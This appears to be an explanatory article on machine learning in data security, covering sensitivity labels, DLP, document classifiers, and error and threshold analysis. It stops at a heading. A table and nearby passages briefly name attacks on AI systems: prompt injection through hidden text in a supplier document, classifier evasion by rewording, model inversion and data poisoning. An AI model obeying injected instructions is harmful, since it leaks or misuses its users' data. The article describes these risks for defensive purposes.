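# Machine learning and data security: defences, new attack surfaces and misclassified data

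## Data security, sensitivity labels and the places machine learning enters

Data security is the practice of keeping data from people and programs that have no right to read, change or destroy it, while keeping it usable for everyone else. Machine learning, which builds programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules, can both strengthen and weaken data security. Organisations train models to find sensitive files and detect theft. They also train models on sensitive files and give AI assistants access to the folders that hold them, and both practices can leak data such as payroll records.

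The U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title, which covers federal information systems, defines information security as protection that provides confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it, and includes being able to show that a record is authentic. Availability means that those who need the information can get it reliably and on time. These aims can conflict. If a firm keeps its drawings in a safe with a single key, they are well protected from disclosure, but production may stop when the keyholder is ill. The federal *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* equate a loss of confidentiality with unauthorised disclosure, so a payroll file that reaches the wrong colleague counts as a loss even if the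 colleague does nothing with it.

### What a label sets in motion

Organisations have too many documents to decide how to protect each one individually, so they sort their data into a few levels and attach a sensitivity label to each item, such as Public, Confidential or Secret, that indicates how people and software must handle it. *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, keeps the label, which names the kind of data, separate from the list of protection requirements linked to that kind. In its example, the list includes encryption in storage and in transit, a check against tampering, access for one group only, and retention for at least two years. Keeping the two separate makes sense because the legal definition of health information, for example, stays the same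 for years while the technology for protecting it changes.

Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* describes how these labels work in office software. An administrator creates a label and chooses its settings. When someone applies the label to a document, the software can encrypt the file so that only certain people can open it, and can limit what each of them may do, for example by letting colleagues edit the file but an outside partner only view it. It can also add a watermark to the pages. The label is stored as clear text in the file's metadata (data about the file, such as its author and date) so that other companies' programs can read it and act on it.

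Data loss prevention (DLP) software can use labels in this way. It inspects data and blocks or reports transfers that break policy, such as an email to an outside address with an attachment labelled Secret. DLP can also work from the content alone. *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* (Bertram, 2026) describes a rule for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. If an employee's question contains something like a credit card number, the rule stops Copilot from searching the web, and Copilot answers from internal files instead.

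Microsoft lets administrators create sensitivity labels with no protection settings, so a file labelled "Confidential" may not be encrypted. Labels also need protection themselves, since people can alter or delete unprotected ones, as Newhouse and colleagues warn. If someone changes an unencrypted file's label from Secret to Public, every rule that looks for the Secret label stops applying to that file. By default, Microsoft's software asks users to justify lowering a label, which leaves a record of the change but does not prevent it.

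### Two meanings of "classification"

Security staff use "classification" to mean choosing a handling label. In machine learning, the word means assigning an item to one of any set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or invoice and résumé. The program that does this, usually a trained model, is called a classifier, and its output is a predicted class. A predicted class doesn't determine how an item is encrypted or who can access it until somebody writes a rule that turns the class into a label.

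In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer of machine parts stores 1,000,000 documents, of which 20,000 (2 per cent) are sensitive: design records, customer contracts and payroll files. The company runs a classifier that labels the documents, a language model fine-tuned on its own records, and an assistant that reads the files to answer employees' questions.

To build the classifier, staff first collect examples. Microsoft's *Create a custom trainable classifier* specifies 50 to 500 documents that belong to the category and 150 to 1,500 that do not, all picked by hand. The program turns each document into numbers, for example by noting which words occur in it, and gives every word a weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the scores for the examples mostly match the classes people assigned. The weights then stay fixed while the program scores new documents.

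Suppose the manufacturer wants to detect design records, and training has produced a weight of 1.5 for "tolerance", 1.0 for "alloy" and −2.0 for "newsletter", with a starting value of −1. The program adds the weights of the words present to the starting value to get a sum *s*, then converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A note containing "tolerance" and "alloy" has a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. If an engineer pastes the same note into the staff newsletter template, the sum drops to −0.5 and the score to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the program classes the original note as a design record but not the pasted copy. Real classifiers have far more weights and can take account of word order, but they also learn their weights from examples and use them to calculate scores.

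An automatic rule often joins the two kinds of classification. Microsoft's *Classify data using trainable classifiers* describes policies that apply sensitivity labels based on a classifier's result. The manufacturer has such a policy: design records get the label Confidential, and documents that no rule catches keep the default, Public, which carries no encryption. An encrypting default would be safer, but Microsoft advises against one for documents because outside recipients may be unable to open the files. So the note in the newsletter template stays Public. The software leaves it unencrypted, the DLP rule for Confidential attachments lets it out by email, and the assistant will quote it to anyone who can open the folder. These controls all work as designed, but they act on a label that is wrong because the classifier predicted the wrong class.

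The opposite error also does damage. If a classifier labels a harmless document as a trade secret, staff cannot open it. This loss of availability matters little for a canteen menu but more for a safety sheet. How often each error occurs depends on the classifier's recall, the share of sensitive items that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged items that are truly sensitive.

Labels can also be wrong when the classifier is right, so a good test score for the model doesn't guarantee accurate labels. The policy may assign the wrong label to a class, or someone may add salary figures to a file that contained nothing sensitive when it was labelled. People also mislabel files, and Microsoft cautions that mandatory labelling without user training can produce inaccurate labels.

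Organisations automate data labelling because of the volume of data they hold. In *Data Classification Practices*, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) cite research estimating that 80 to 90 per cent of organisational data is unstructured, meaning documents, emails, images and other material without the fixed fields of a database. For this NIST project, they ran commercial labelling tools over 25,884 synthetic files containing fictitious patient and billing details. One tool marked 12,431 files "Privacy High" and 10,363 "Health Information High". Checking the labels for errors was outside the project's scope, so the counts show that such tools can process files in these numbers, but not how many of the labels were correct.

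### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To write an answer, it makes that prediction, adds the result to the text and repeats. Developers do the expensive training once. A company can then fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training for a while on its own text. The manufacturer has fine-tuned its model on years of service reports, and the model can now reproduce the firm's part numbers and turns of phrase.

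Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, sometimes precisely enough that the model can reproduce a passage of the training data word for word. Nobody can find that passage in the weights, label it and restrict it to the payroll department, as they could with a document. Anyone with permission to query the model may be able to extract it.

Retrieval avoids this difficulty. When an employee asks the assistant about a warranty clause, search software finds the relevant passages in the company's files and copies them into the model's input. The model writes its answer from them, and its weights do not change. Since each passage comes from a file that still has an owner, a label and a list of permitted readers, the system can check the employee's rights at every question. Bertram explains that Microsoft's Copilot runs each prompt with the permissions of the person who typed it and cannot reach a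 document that this person cannot open. If a label has encrypted the file, Copilot returns the content only to users who also have the right to copy from it. A correct label with encryption can therefore hold back text that the folder's permissions alone would have let through.

An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to send mail, run code or change files. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Congress's audit office, describes agents as systems that operate autonomously on complex tasks and make decisions as conditions change. Agents pose a much greater security risk than assistants that only answer questions. Such an assistant can disclose or misquote a drawing, but an agent with edit rights can also overwrite the drawing or delete its folder, which puts integrity and availability at risk as well.

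### Guarding, holding and handling data

How a model can fail depends on what it does with sensitive data. The manufacturer's labelling classifier protects data, as would a program that monitors the network for signs of theft. The fine-tuned model holds data, in the sense that traces of the service reports remain in its weights. The assistant handles data by fetching files and passing on their contents, as an agent would. These roles can overlap. If the manufacturer ran the assistant on its fine-tuned model, the assistant would both hold and handle the firm's records.

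This division is based on how each model relates to the data. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft, instead divide the field by the defender's task: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Their scheme suits an organisation planning its whole security programme. To find where a payroll file might leak, it is more useful to ask which models protect the file, which were trained on it and which can open it.

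A model that guards data can itself be attacked. GAO reports that AI improves defenders' tools, such as those for analysing network traffic, but that generative AI brings new risks that can enlarge the attack surface, the points where an attacker can try to get in. In a presentation on NIST's work, Vassilev sorts attackers' goals into disrupting access to a model, causing incorrect output, and learning about the training data. These goals correspond closely to the three aims of security. NIST has since moved its attention towards agents, the focus of its draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), published in November.

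Data can leak without an attacker. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts see the breadth of those permissions as the problem. Attackers can also target Copilot. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, describes a flaw that could have let an attacker steal sensitive Copilot data after a single click. The table gives one cause of each kind, with and without an attacker, for the manufacturer's systems.

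| Role and system | Accidental cause | Malicious cause |
|---|---|---|
| Guards data: labelling classifier | Data drift: after a merger, drawings arrive in a format that the training examples lacked, and the classifier passes them as harmless | Evasion: an employee rewords a design file until the classifier passes it |
| Holds data: fine-tuned model | A payroll file with the wrong label, Public, ends up in the training set | Model inversion: an outsider studies the model's answers to reconstruct training records |
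| Handles data: assistant | A list of planned layoffs sits in a folder open to all staff, and the assistant quotes from it | Prompt injection: text hidden in a supplier's document acts as an instruction to the assistant |

The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance on such failures, *AI Data Security*, in May 2025 with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends ten practices, from recording where data came from to deleting it securely, and discusses three risks in detail: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data (including data poisoning, the corruption of training data to change what a model learns) and data drift.

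Accidents and attacks can look alike from outside. If a classifier begins to miss design records, the cause may be a new format or a dishonest engineer. NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change points to drift and abrupt change to an attempt to compromise the model. This is a weak guide, because one of NSA's own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which is an abrupt change.

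## Labelling documents by sensitivity with a classifier

A poor labelling method flags harmless documents and misses sensitive ones. For example, it would flag a tutorial on the manufacturer's intranet about connecting a program to a cloud storage service, because the tutorial contains an access key (a string that one program uses as a password to another), even though the key is made up and only shows readers where to paste their own. It would miss a memo in which a director considers buying a competitor, because the memo is ordinary business prose with no Confidential marking, account numbers or personal details, even though a leak could stop the purchase.

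### Patterns and word counts

The simplest method searches for text of a known shape. A programmer writes a regular expression, a formula that describes a string, such as three digits, then two, then four for a US Social Security number. Software can check some data further. For example, the last digit of a payment card number depends on the others, so software can discard nine out of ten random sixteen-digit strings. Patterns are fast, and anyone can see why one matched, but they ignore the surrounding text. Weaver, Shen and Johnson explain in *Improving Data Loss Prevention accuracy with AI-powered context analysis*, a post by the network company Cloudflare, that Social Security numbers look much like taxpayer numbers, bank accounts and phone numbers. Requiring a keyword such as "SSN" nearby helps only partly, because people mistype keywords and many genuine numbers have none near them.

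A pattern flags the tutorial because its placeholder key has the same format as a real one. The director's memo about the merger has no fixed format to match. Searching for the keyword "merger" would find the memo, but also every press cutting about other firms' mergers. If the director wrote only "Project Heron", the search would miss the memo.

A word-frequency model takes in the whole vocabulary of a document. The classifier in the earlier worked example registered only whether a word was present. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) also counts how often the word occurs in the document and how rare it is elsewhere:

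TF-IDF = *tf* × ln(*N*/*n*)

Here *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. Suppose that 1,000 of the manufacturer's 1,000,000 documents contain "valuation" and 500,000 contain "meeting". One occurrence of "valuation" has a value of ln(1,000) = 6.9, and one of "meeting" has a value of ln(2) = 0.7. Logistic regression, the weighted sum and score formula from the earlier example, multiplies each value by a learned weight.

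Such a model can label the tutorial as not sensitive, since words like "install" and "example" lower the score. It can also flag the memo if the training examples included papers on acquisitions. But it ignores word order, and it will have trouble telling the memo from the press release that announces the deal a year later in much the same words. Its great advantage is that it needs little computing power. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compared six models on 16,000 US diplomatic cables and tuned the logistic regression in about six minutes without a graphics processor.

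### Transformers and prompted language models

A transformer is a neural network that represents each word based on the words around it, so it represents "key" differently next to "paste your own here" than in a live server's settings. BERT, the transformer that did best on the cables, first learns general English. Its developers hid 15 per cent of the word pieces in a large body of text and trained the network to restore them from the context on both sides. An organisation then adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the network on its own labelled documents.

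A fine-tuned BERT may be able to separate the memo from the press release, because it can distinguish "we should offer" from "we have acquired" by more than vocabulary. However, it can only read a limited length of text. Zainab and colleagues set the limit at 256 word pieces, while the median sensitive cable ran to 276 words, so BERT classified more than half of the sensitive cables from incomplete text. It would miss a paragraph about the takeover on page four of a board pack. The researchers also point out that any change of policy means retraining. If the manufacturer decides that supplier prices are now confidential, somebody has to relabel examples and train the model again.

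A prompted language model can be adapted just by editing its instructions. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested one on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House records. Reviewers had marked 1,291 of them as deliberative, meaning opinion or advice given before a decision, which US agencies may withhold from the public. Deliberative content is similar to the merger memo in that no fixed string identifies it as sensitive. The model, Qwen3.5 9B, is small enough to run on a single graphics card. With a one-line prompt asking whether a sentence was deliberative, it identified 46 per cent of the deliberative sentences.

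Larooij and Graus then had the model work through two questions before answering (is the decision still open, and is this opinion or fact?) and gave it five worked examples of sentences it tended to get wrong. Recall rose to 80 per cent, but precision fell from 71 to 54 per cent, so nearly half the flags were false alarms. A BERT model trained on such sentences had reached 71 per cent recall at 73 per cent precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, reached 81 per cent recall with the one-line question alone.

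Recall dropped below 50 per cent when a second copy of Qwen, the small model, reviewed the first copy's answers and a third settled disputes. In the disputes that Larooij and Graus analysed, the reviewing copies wrongly cleared 476 deliberative sentences and caught only 129 that the first copy had missed. An organisation that labels documents by prompting a model therefore has to test each prompt with the model it will use. These tests covered isolated sentences from two officials' files, and a whole document would give a model more context.

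### TorchSight: fine-tuning a local language model

In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) combined the two approaches by fine-tuning a language model to label documents. The resulting open-source system, TorchSight, uses Qwen 3.5 27B, fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each large weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction from two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*. In TorchSight, the width of the narrow matrices, *r*, is 128, and α, which scales the correction, is 256. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, training adjusts 1.28 million numbers instead of 25 million. The compressed, tuned model runs on an Apple computer with 32 GB of memory and takes 4.4 seconds per document.

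The training set had 78,358 samples. GPT-4 wrote about half of them, and most of the rest came from 13 openly licensed sources such as vulnerability reports, company filings and emails. A further 8 per cent were deliberately hard cases, also from GPT-4, including safe documents that, like the tutorial, look dangerous. Each sample belonged to one of seven categories (personal information, credentials, financial, medical, confidential, malicious and safe), which divide into 51 subcategories.

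Dobrovolskyi tested the system on 1,000 synthetic documents, 250 of them safe, and on 500 documents from public datasets. All the language models received the same prompt and at most the first 6,000 characters of each document.

| Method | Accuracy, 1,000 synthetic documents | Safe documents wrongly flagged | Accuracy, 500 external documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns alone | 52.7% | 12.8% | – |
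| Qwen 3.5 27B, untuned | 86.3% | – | 86.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, tuned | 95.0% | 2.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | 22.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 33.2% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 48.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 63.2% | 82.0% |

The patterns labelled 84 per cent of the credentials correctly but matched none of the confidential or medical documents. They also flagged tutorials with placeholder keys, but they raised fewer false alarms on safe documents than any of the commercial models, which found nearly all the credentials but flagged a lot of harmless technical text as leaks.

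The tuned model was weakest on medical documents, with a recall of 68 per cent. It classed 22 of the 100 medical documents as personal information and 10 as confidential. It labelled none of them as safe, so the harm depends on how the security policy treats the three sensitive categories. If all three have the same encryption and the same permitted readers, the errors do no harm. But a hospital that lets clinicians open medical files and restricts personal data to the HR department would lock doctors out of mislabelled records they need.

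Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score by 8.7 points to 95.0. The untuned model, with the same prompt, already beat all four commercial models by more than six points. This is odd for a model that runs on a desktop computer, and suggests that the test measured fit to this prompt and these categories as much as general ability. Tuning improved subcategory accuracy more, from 19.0 to 48.2 per cent, but over half the subcategory labels were still wrong. GPT-5 scored 11.6 per cent on subcategories, partly because it made up subcategory names.

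There are good reasons to be cautious about the 95 per cent figure. Dobrovolskyi alone designed the categories, the training data, the model and the synthetic benchmark, so the test documents probably resemble the training documents. Two reviewers later found errors in the benchmark's labels. The figure is also for the best of three versions of the model; the other two scored about 93 per cent. The commercial models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones. The test prompt was their first exposure to the categories, and nobody adapted it to suit those models.

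The external documents are a fairer check, but the training data included other documents of five of the six kinds in that set. On the sixth, a collection of 100 medical transcriptions, the tuned model scored 82 per cent, while the untuned Qwen, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored 100. Fine-tuning had therefore made the model worse on the one source that was new to it. A company that tunes a classifier should hold back at least one whole source of documents from training to check for the same problem.

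Newer commercial models still make many labelling errors. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, gave 105 synthetic clinic documents to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The models picked the right one of seven sensitivity levels for 78 to 86 per cent of the documents, even though the prompt named each document's type, which usually determines the level. TorchSight was tested on different documents and classes, so the results cannot be used to rank the newer models against it. A single label fits some documents badly, whichever model assigns it. The newer models' errors clustered on records that mix clinical and financial content, much as TorchSight's clustered on medical files full of personal details.

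### What context adds

Davis (2026) argues in *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, a paper from the security training institute SANS, that commercial DLP tools still rely mostly on regular expressions and keywords, although whether data is sensitive depends on its context. Davis proposes using language models, large or small, to check what staff upload to AI chatbots.

Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, measured how much context helps in detecting sensitive data. They labelled by hand which of the 2,061 columns in 66 real tables were sensitive in context. A column of addresses, for example, may list people's homes or a firm's public offices, and only the rest of the table shows which. In their method, a language model is first given a column's name and five of its values, and assigns the column a type, such as email address. If that type can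 identify a person, the model is then given all the table's headings and five sample rows, and classifies the column as sensitive or not in that table.

Google's Cloud DLP and Microsoft's Presidio, two widely used tools that treat every match as sensitive, found 63 and 62 per cent of the sensitive columns, and only about half of their flags were correct. Qwen3 14B found 97 per cent after the first step alone, which identifies data types, with a precision of 57 per cent. The second step, which looks at the whole table, raised precision to 73 per cent and lowered recall only slightly, to 94 per cent. So the language model found more sensitive columns because it recognised types better, and looking at the whole table mainly removed false alarms. Giving the model the whole table at once, without the typing step, lowered recall to 89 per cent.

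Whether a document is sensitive can depend on facts outside it. Hospital coordinates, for example, are harmless in most countries but dangerous in a war zone. For such cases, Telkamp and Hulsebos had software fetch the relevant country's data-sharing rules and add them to the prompt. They tested this on 23 humanitarian tables, nine of which contained sensitive data. GPT-4o-mini caught all nine with or without the rules, but the rules cut its false alarms from ten to four. Qwen3 8B's false alarms fell from seven to two, but it began to miss two of the nine sensitive tables. Gemma 3 12B raised one more false alarm with the rules than without them. The results show that written rules can help, but 23 tables are too few to show much about which model uses them best. Two humanitarian data experts found the models' explanations, which cited the relevant rule, useful for their own reviews.

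The manufacturer's equivalent would be a list of its secret projects and their code names. A model with that list in its prompt could recognise a memo about Project Heron. The list would be as sensitive as the memo, so it matters where the model runs.

### Cloud or local classification

Sending a document to an outside service to check whether it may leave the company already discloses it. Contracts can restrict what the provider does with the text, and Telkamp and Hulsebos consider commercial models under such terms workable and low-maintenance. Dobrovolskyi objects that the documents still pass through someone else's machines. Larooij and Graus note that sending government records awaiting review to an outside service is often legally or politically impossible. The objection is weaker for a firm that already keeps all its files with a cloud provider and uses that provider's classifier,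 since the text reaches no new recipient.

How much performance a company loses by running models locally depends on the task. On the White House sentences, the best local set-up came within about a point of Gemini 2.5 Flash in both recall and precision. On the 66 tables, Qwen3 14B reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.82, compared with 0.88 for a pipeline that sent the second step to GPT-4o-mini.

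The gap is wider when a model has to black out the exact sensitive words. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models on 200 documents, using a score that rewards covering sensitive words and penalises covering too much. Large commercial models averaged 0.71 and the best small ones 0.58. One of those small models is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* reports that the model removes eight kinds of personal data, struggles with languages other than English, and comes with advice to have people check its output in sensitive uses.

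A company could use such a model to mask names and numbers and send only the remaining text to a stronger model in the cloud. That works for an invoice, but a merger memo is still recognisable as one without its names, and the price and reasoning remain in the text. For unmarked business secrets, a local model or a cloud service that the company already trusts with its files is safer.

### Choosing the classes and combining the methods

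An organisation should choose its classes according to how it intends to treat its documents. If two kinds of file get the same encryption and the same readers, training a classifier to separate them adds errors without improving protection. TorchSight was 95 per cent accurate on seven categories and 48 per cent accurate on 51 subcategories, which is another reason to keep the list short. Fine-grained classes can serve as hints to a human reviewer, but at that accuracy they should not trigger encryption or block an email.

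A labelling scheme should also keep sensitivity separate from other properties. TorchSight's "malicious" category mixes sensitivity with whether a file is harmful. A phishing email needs quarantine, not a restricted list of readers, and a file can be both malicious and confidential. For documents with several kinds of sensitive content, such as a patient's invoice, the scheme must either allow several classes at once or state which one takes precedence. TorchSight does the latter, keeping only the most severe finding.

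Before anyone trains a model, people should check whether they apply the definitions the same way. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 participants to redact documents. The participants removed 89.4 per cent of the items that the benchmark counts as always sensitive and left 94.1 per cent of the harmless text alone. They removed an average of 47.7 per cent of the items whose sensitivity depends on context, but some people removed nearly all of these and others hardly any. A classifier trained on both groups' labels would not learn a consistent boundary between sensitive and harmless text. The manufacturer could have two people label the same hundred borderline documents separately and settle each disagreement with a written rule, for example that plans for unannounced acquisitions are Confidential even when they mention only a code name. The same rules can later go into a model's prompt.

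Deciding who may read a document is a separate task, and models do it badly. In the tests by Thornton and colleagues, the models reproduced the clinic's list of permitted job roles for between 23 and 80 per cent of documents. Repeating the same request five times produced different lists for some documents, which changed between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions, depending on the model. Taking a majority vote over the five runs did not reliably help. A lab report does not state which roles the clinic allows to see it, so even a more capable model cannot find the answer in the text. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model draft the description of a document's content and that an accountable person approve who gets access, but they have not yet tested this.

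A system can combine patterns with a model. In the Cloudflare design that Weaver and colleagues describe, a pattern runs first. When it matches, the system removes the matched string and converts the surrounding text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It then finds the most similar earlier matches that the customer's staff had reported as right or wrong. The text around a key in a tutorial, for example, resembles the text around past false alarms, so the system lowers its confidence in the match. These steps typically add 0.4 seconds, but only to requests with a match. Weaver and colleagues report a significant drop in false positives but give no figures, and the version they describe handles only English.

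This order misses the merger memo, because no pattern matches it and the model never runs. The model therefore also has to run on documents in which the patterns found nothing. At TorchSight's speeds, the patterns would take about 200 seconds to check the manufacturer's million documents, while the tuned model would take 51 days on one machine. The company can start by running the model on the directors', finance and design folders, and afterwards run it only on new and changed files. If a pattern finds a key in a file that the model classes as a tutorial, someone should still check it, because authors sometimes paste a working key into an example.

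## Measuring the classifier's errors and setting its threshold

Before the manufacturer lets a classifier label its files, it needs to know how many sensitive documents the classifier will miss and how many harmless ones it will flag. Staff run the classifier on documents whose correct labels they know and count the results in a table called a confusion matrix. The one below is for BERT, which did best when Zainab and colleagues tested classifiers on US diplomatic cables. The counts are calculated from their published rates and the number of cables in each class.

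| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive cables | 7,268 (true positives) | 1,119 (false negatives) | 8,387 |
| Harmless cables | 614 (false positives) | 6,999 (true negatives) | 7,613 |

Three measures come from this table:

- Recall = true positives / all sensitive cables = 7,268 / 8,387 = 86.66 per cent
- Precision = true positives / all flagged cables = 7,268 / 7,882 = 92.21 per cent
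- False positive rate = false positives / all harmless cables = 614 / 7,613 = 8.1 per cent

Recall and the false positive rate each use a single row of the confusion matrix, so adding more harmless cables of the same kind to the test doesn't change them. Precision falls because it uses both rows.

### Leftover markings and other shortcuts

The official who wrote each cable also gave it a label. Zainab and colleagues counted Unclassified and For Official Use Only cables as harmless, and everything from Limited Official Use to Secret as sensitive. The text of a cable often repeats its label, so a model can score well just by finding the label there, a problem called label leakage. A model that relies on such markings would miss the director's merger memo, which has none.

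To build their test set, Strategic 16K, the researchers deleted three kinds of leftover marking: letter codes such as (C) or (S) at the start of a paragraph, sentences such as "this cable is classified SECRET", and standard distribution notices. They kept ordinary sentences about secrecy, such as those in a cable about nuclear confidentiality agreements. The accuracy of logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts fell from 99.0 per cent on the raw cables to 86.26 per cent on the cleaned ones. Part of this drop may be due to class sizes, which were adjusted in the cleaned sample but not in the raw collection.

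The researchers then looked at the 15 most predictive words for each class and found only general English vocabulary. That rules out the crudest label leaks, but the models could still be using document length as a shortcut, because the median sensitive cable has 276 words and the median harmless one has 64. Zainab and colleagues report that length alone predicted the label much less accurately than any of their models, though they give no figure. The models learned something besides length, but length may still account for part of their scores. A test on sensitive and harmless cables of equal length would settle this. The answer matters to the manufacturer because its merger memo is short and its public product catalogue is long, the opposite of the pattern in the cables.

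A model can also learn the topic of a document instead of its sensitivity. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) applied machine learning to nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s and found that those about international negotiations or military operations were more likely to be classified. Topic therefore helps predict sensitivity, but topic alone can't distinguish a merger memo from the later press release about the same deal.

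Flawed tests are common in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from leading conferences and found at least three of ten known pitfalls in every one. A frequent mistake was to calculate TF-IDF values from all the documents before setting aside the test set. Another was to ignore dates, so that a model was trained on later data than it was tested on. Strategic 16K has this second weakness because its cables were split at random.

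### Many false alarms when sensitive documents are rare

Just over half of the test cables were sensitive. This share, called the base rate, is 2 per cent in the manufacturer's archive of a million documents. Suppose a BERT model trained for the company had the same recall and false positive rate as BERT had on the cables. It would flag about 17,300 of the sensitive documents and miss 2,700. It would also flag 8.1 per cent of the 980,000 harmless ones, which is about 79,000. Only 17,300 of its 96,400 flags would be correct, so its precision would be 18 per cent, compared with 92 per cent on the cables.

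For recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same calculation makes small differences between models look much larger. The table below includes ELECTRA, another transformer that Zainab and colleagues tested. They write in one place that it is more than two points behind BERT in accuracy, but the figures here come from their results table, which shows a gap of 0.57 points.

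| Model | Recall | Precision on the cables | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate | False alarms per million documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.66% | 92.21% | 8.1% | 18% | 79,000 |
| ELECTRA | 87.24% | 90.70% | 9.9% | 15% | 97,000 |
| Logistic regression | 86.41% | 87.25% | 13.9% | 11% | 136,000 |

BERT and logistic regression find almost the same number of sensitive documents, but BERT would raise 57,000 fewer false alarms for the company. Even TorchSight, which wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe documents, would raise 19,600 false alarms.

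These projections assume that the rates measured on cables carry over to the company's files, which is doubtful. Canteen menus may be easier to clear than unclassified cables, and drawings may be harder to recognise than diplomatic prose. The projections show that a classifier can score well on a balanced test and still produce a very poor flag list. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still lists neglecting the base rate as a recurring pitfall. Accuracy is also misleading. BERT would label 92 per cent of the archive correctly, while a program that labelled every document Public would score 98 per cent without flagging any of the documents that need protection.

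### Setting the threshold from costs

Many programs flag a document when its score is above 0.5, which is right only if a miss and a false alarm cost the same. Let *p* be the probability that a document is sensitive, C_FP the extra cost of flagging a harmless document and C_FN the extra cost of missing a sensitive one. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and not flagging has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

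*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule in a more general form and warns that people often measure the two costs from different starting points. Suppose that a reviewer's check of a flagged document costs the manufacturer $5, whether or not the document is sensitive. A leaked design record costs $100,000, and one in a thousand unprotected records leaks, so the average loss from a miss is $100. Catching the record would still have cost $5 for the check, so C_FN is $95. With C_FP at $5, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 95), or 5 per cent, so the manufacturer should check any document with at least a 5 per cent chance of being sensitive.

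The company can also use costs to choose between models. With the thresholds used in the test, ELECTRA would find about 116 more sensitive documents in the archive than BERT but raise 17,500 more false alarms, or about 150 for each extra document found. At $5 a check, the company would pay about $750 to avoid an average loss of $100.

Larooij and Graus use a fixed weighting instead. They rank their prompts by F2, which combines precision and recall but counts recall twice as much, because they consider a missed redaction worse than an unnecessary one. Their best prompt for the small model scored 0.73. A majority vote among copies of the model reached 77 per cent precision but only 40 per cent recall, so it scored 0.44. F2 suits their purpose but would be a poor guide for the manufacturer, because in the manufacturer's example a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, and 29 per cent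 of the sentences in Larooij and Graus's test were sensitive.

### Correcting the scores for the real base rate

The 5 per cent rule needs true probabilities, and a classifier's scores reflect the mix of examples in its training data. If half the training documents were sensitive, the model has in effect learned to expect that half of all documents are. Elkan proves how to correct for this. The calculation is simplest with odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). If *b* is the base rate in training and *b*′ the real one, then

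real odds = score odds × [*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)]

If a model is trained on a set that is 52.4 per cent sensitive, like the cables, and used on an archive that is 2 per cent sensitive, the correction divides the odds by 54. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training mix but 9 to 54 in the archive, which is a probability of 14 per cent. To flag every document with a real probability above 5 per cent, the manufacturer must set the threshold on the raw score at 0.74. If it set the threshold at 0.05 instead, staff would have to check documents with as little as a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sensitive.

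Elkan's proof assumes that the archive and the training set differ only in their proportions of sensitive and harmless documents, so that documents of each kind in the archive resemble those in training. It also assumes that the scores are correct probabilities for the training mix, which they often are not. Naive Bayes, a simple word-count method, for example, usually ranks documents well but gives scores too close to 0 or 1.

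Teaching slides from LMU Munich therefore recommend measuring the total cost at many thresholds and choosing the one with the lowest. In their example, on loan applications, the best threshold in practice was far from the theoretical one. Staff should choose the threshold using a validation set, which is a set of labelled documents kept out of both training and the final test. Arp and colleagues warn that tuning the threshold on the test documents makes the classifier look better than it will be in use.

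### Errors in the answer key

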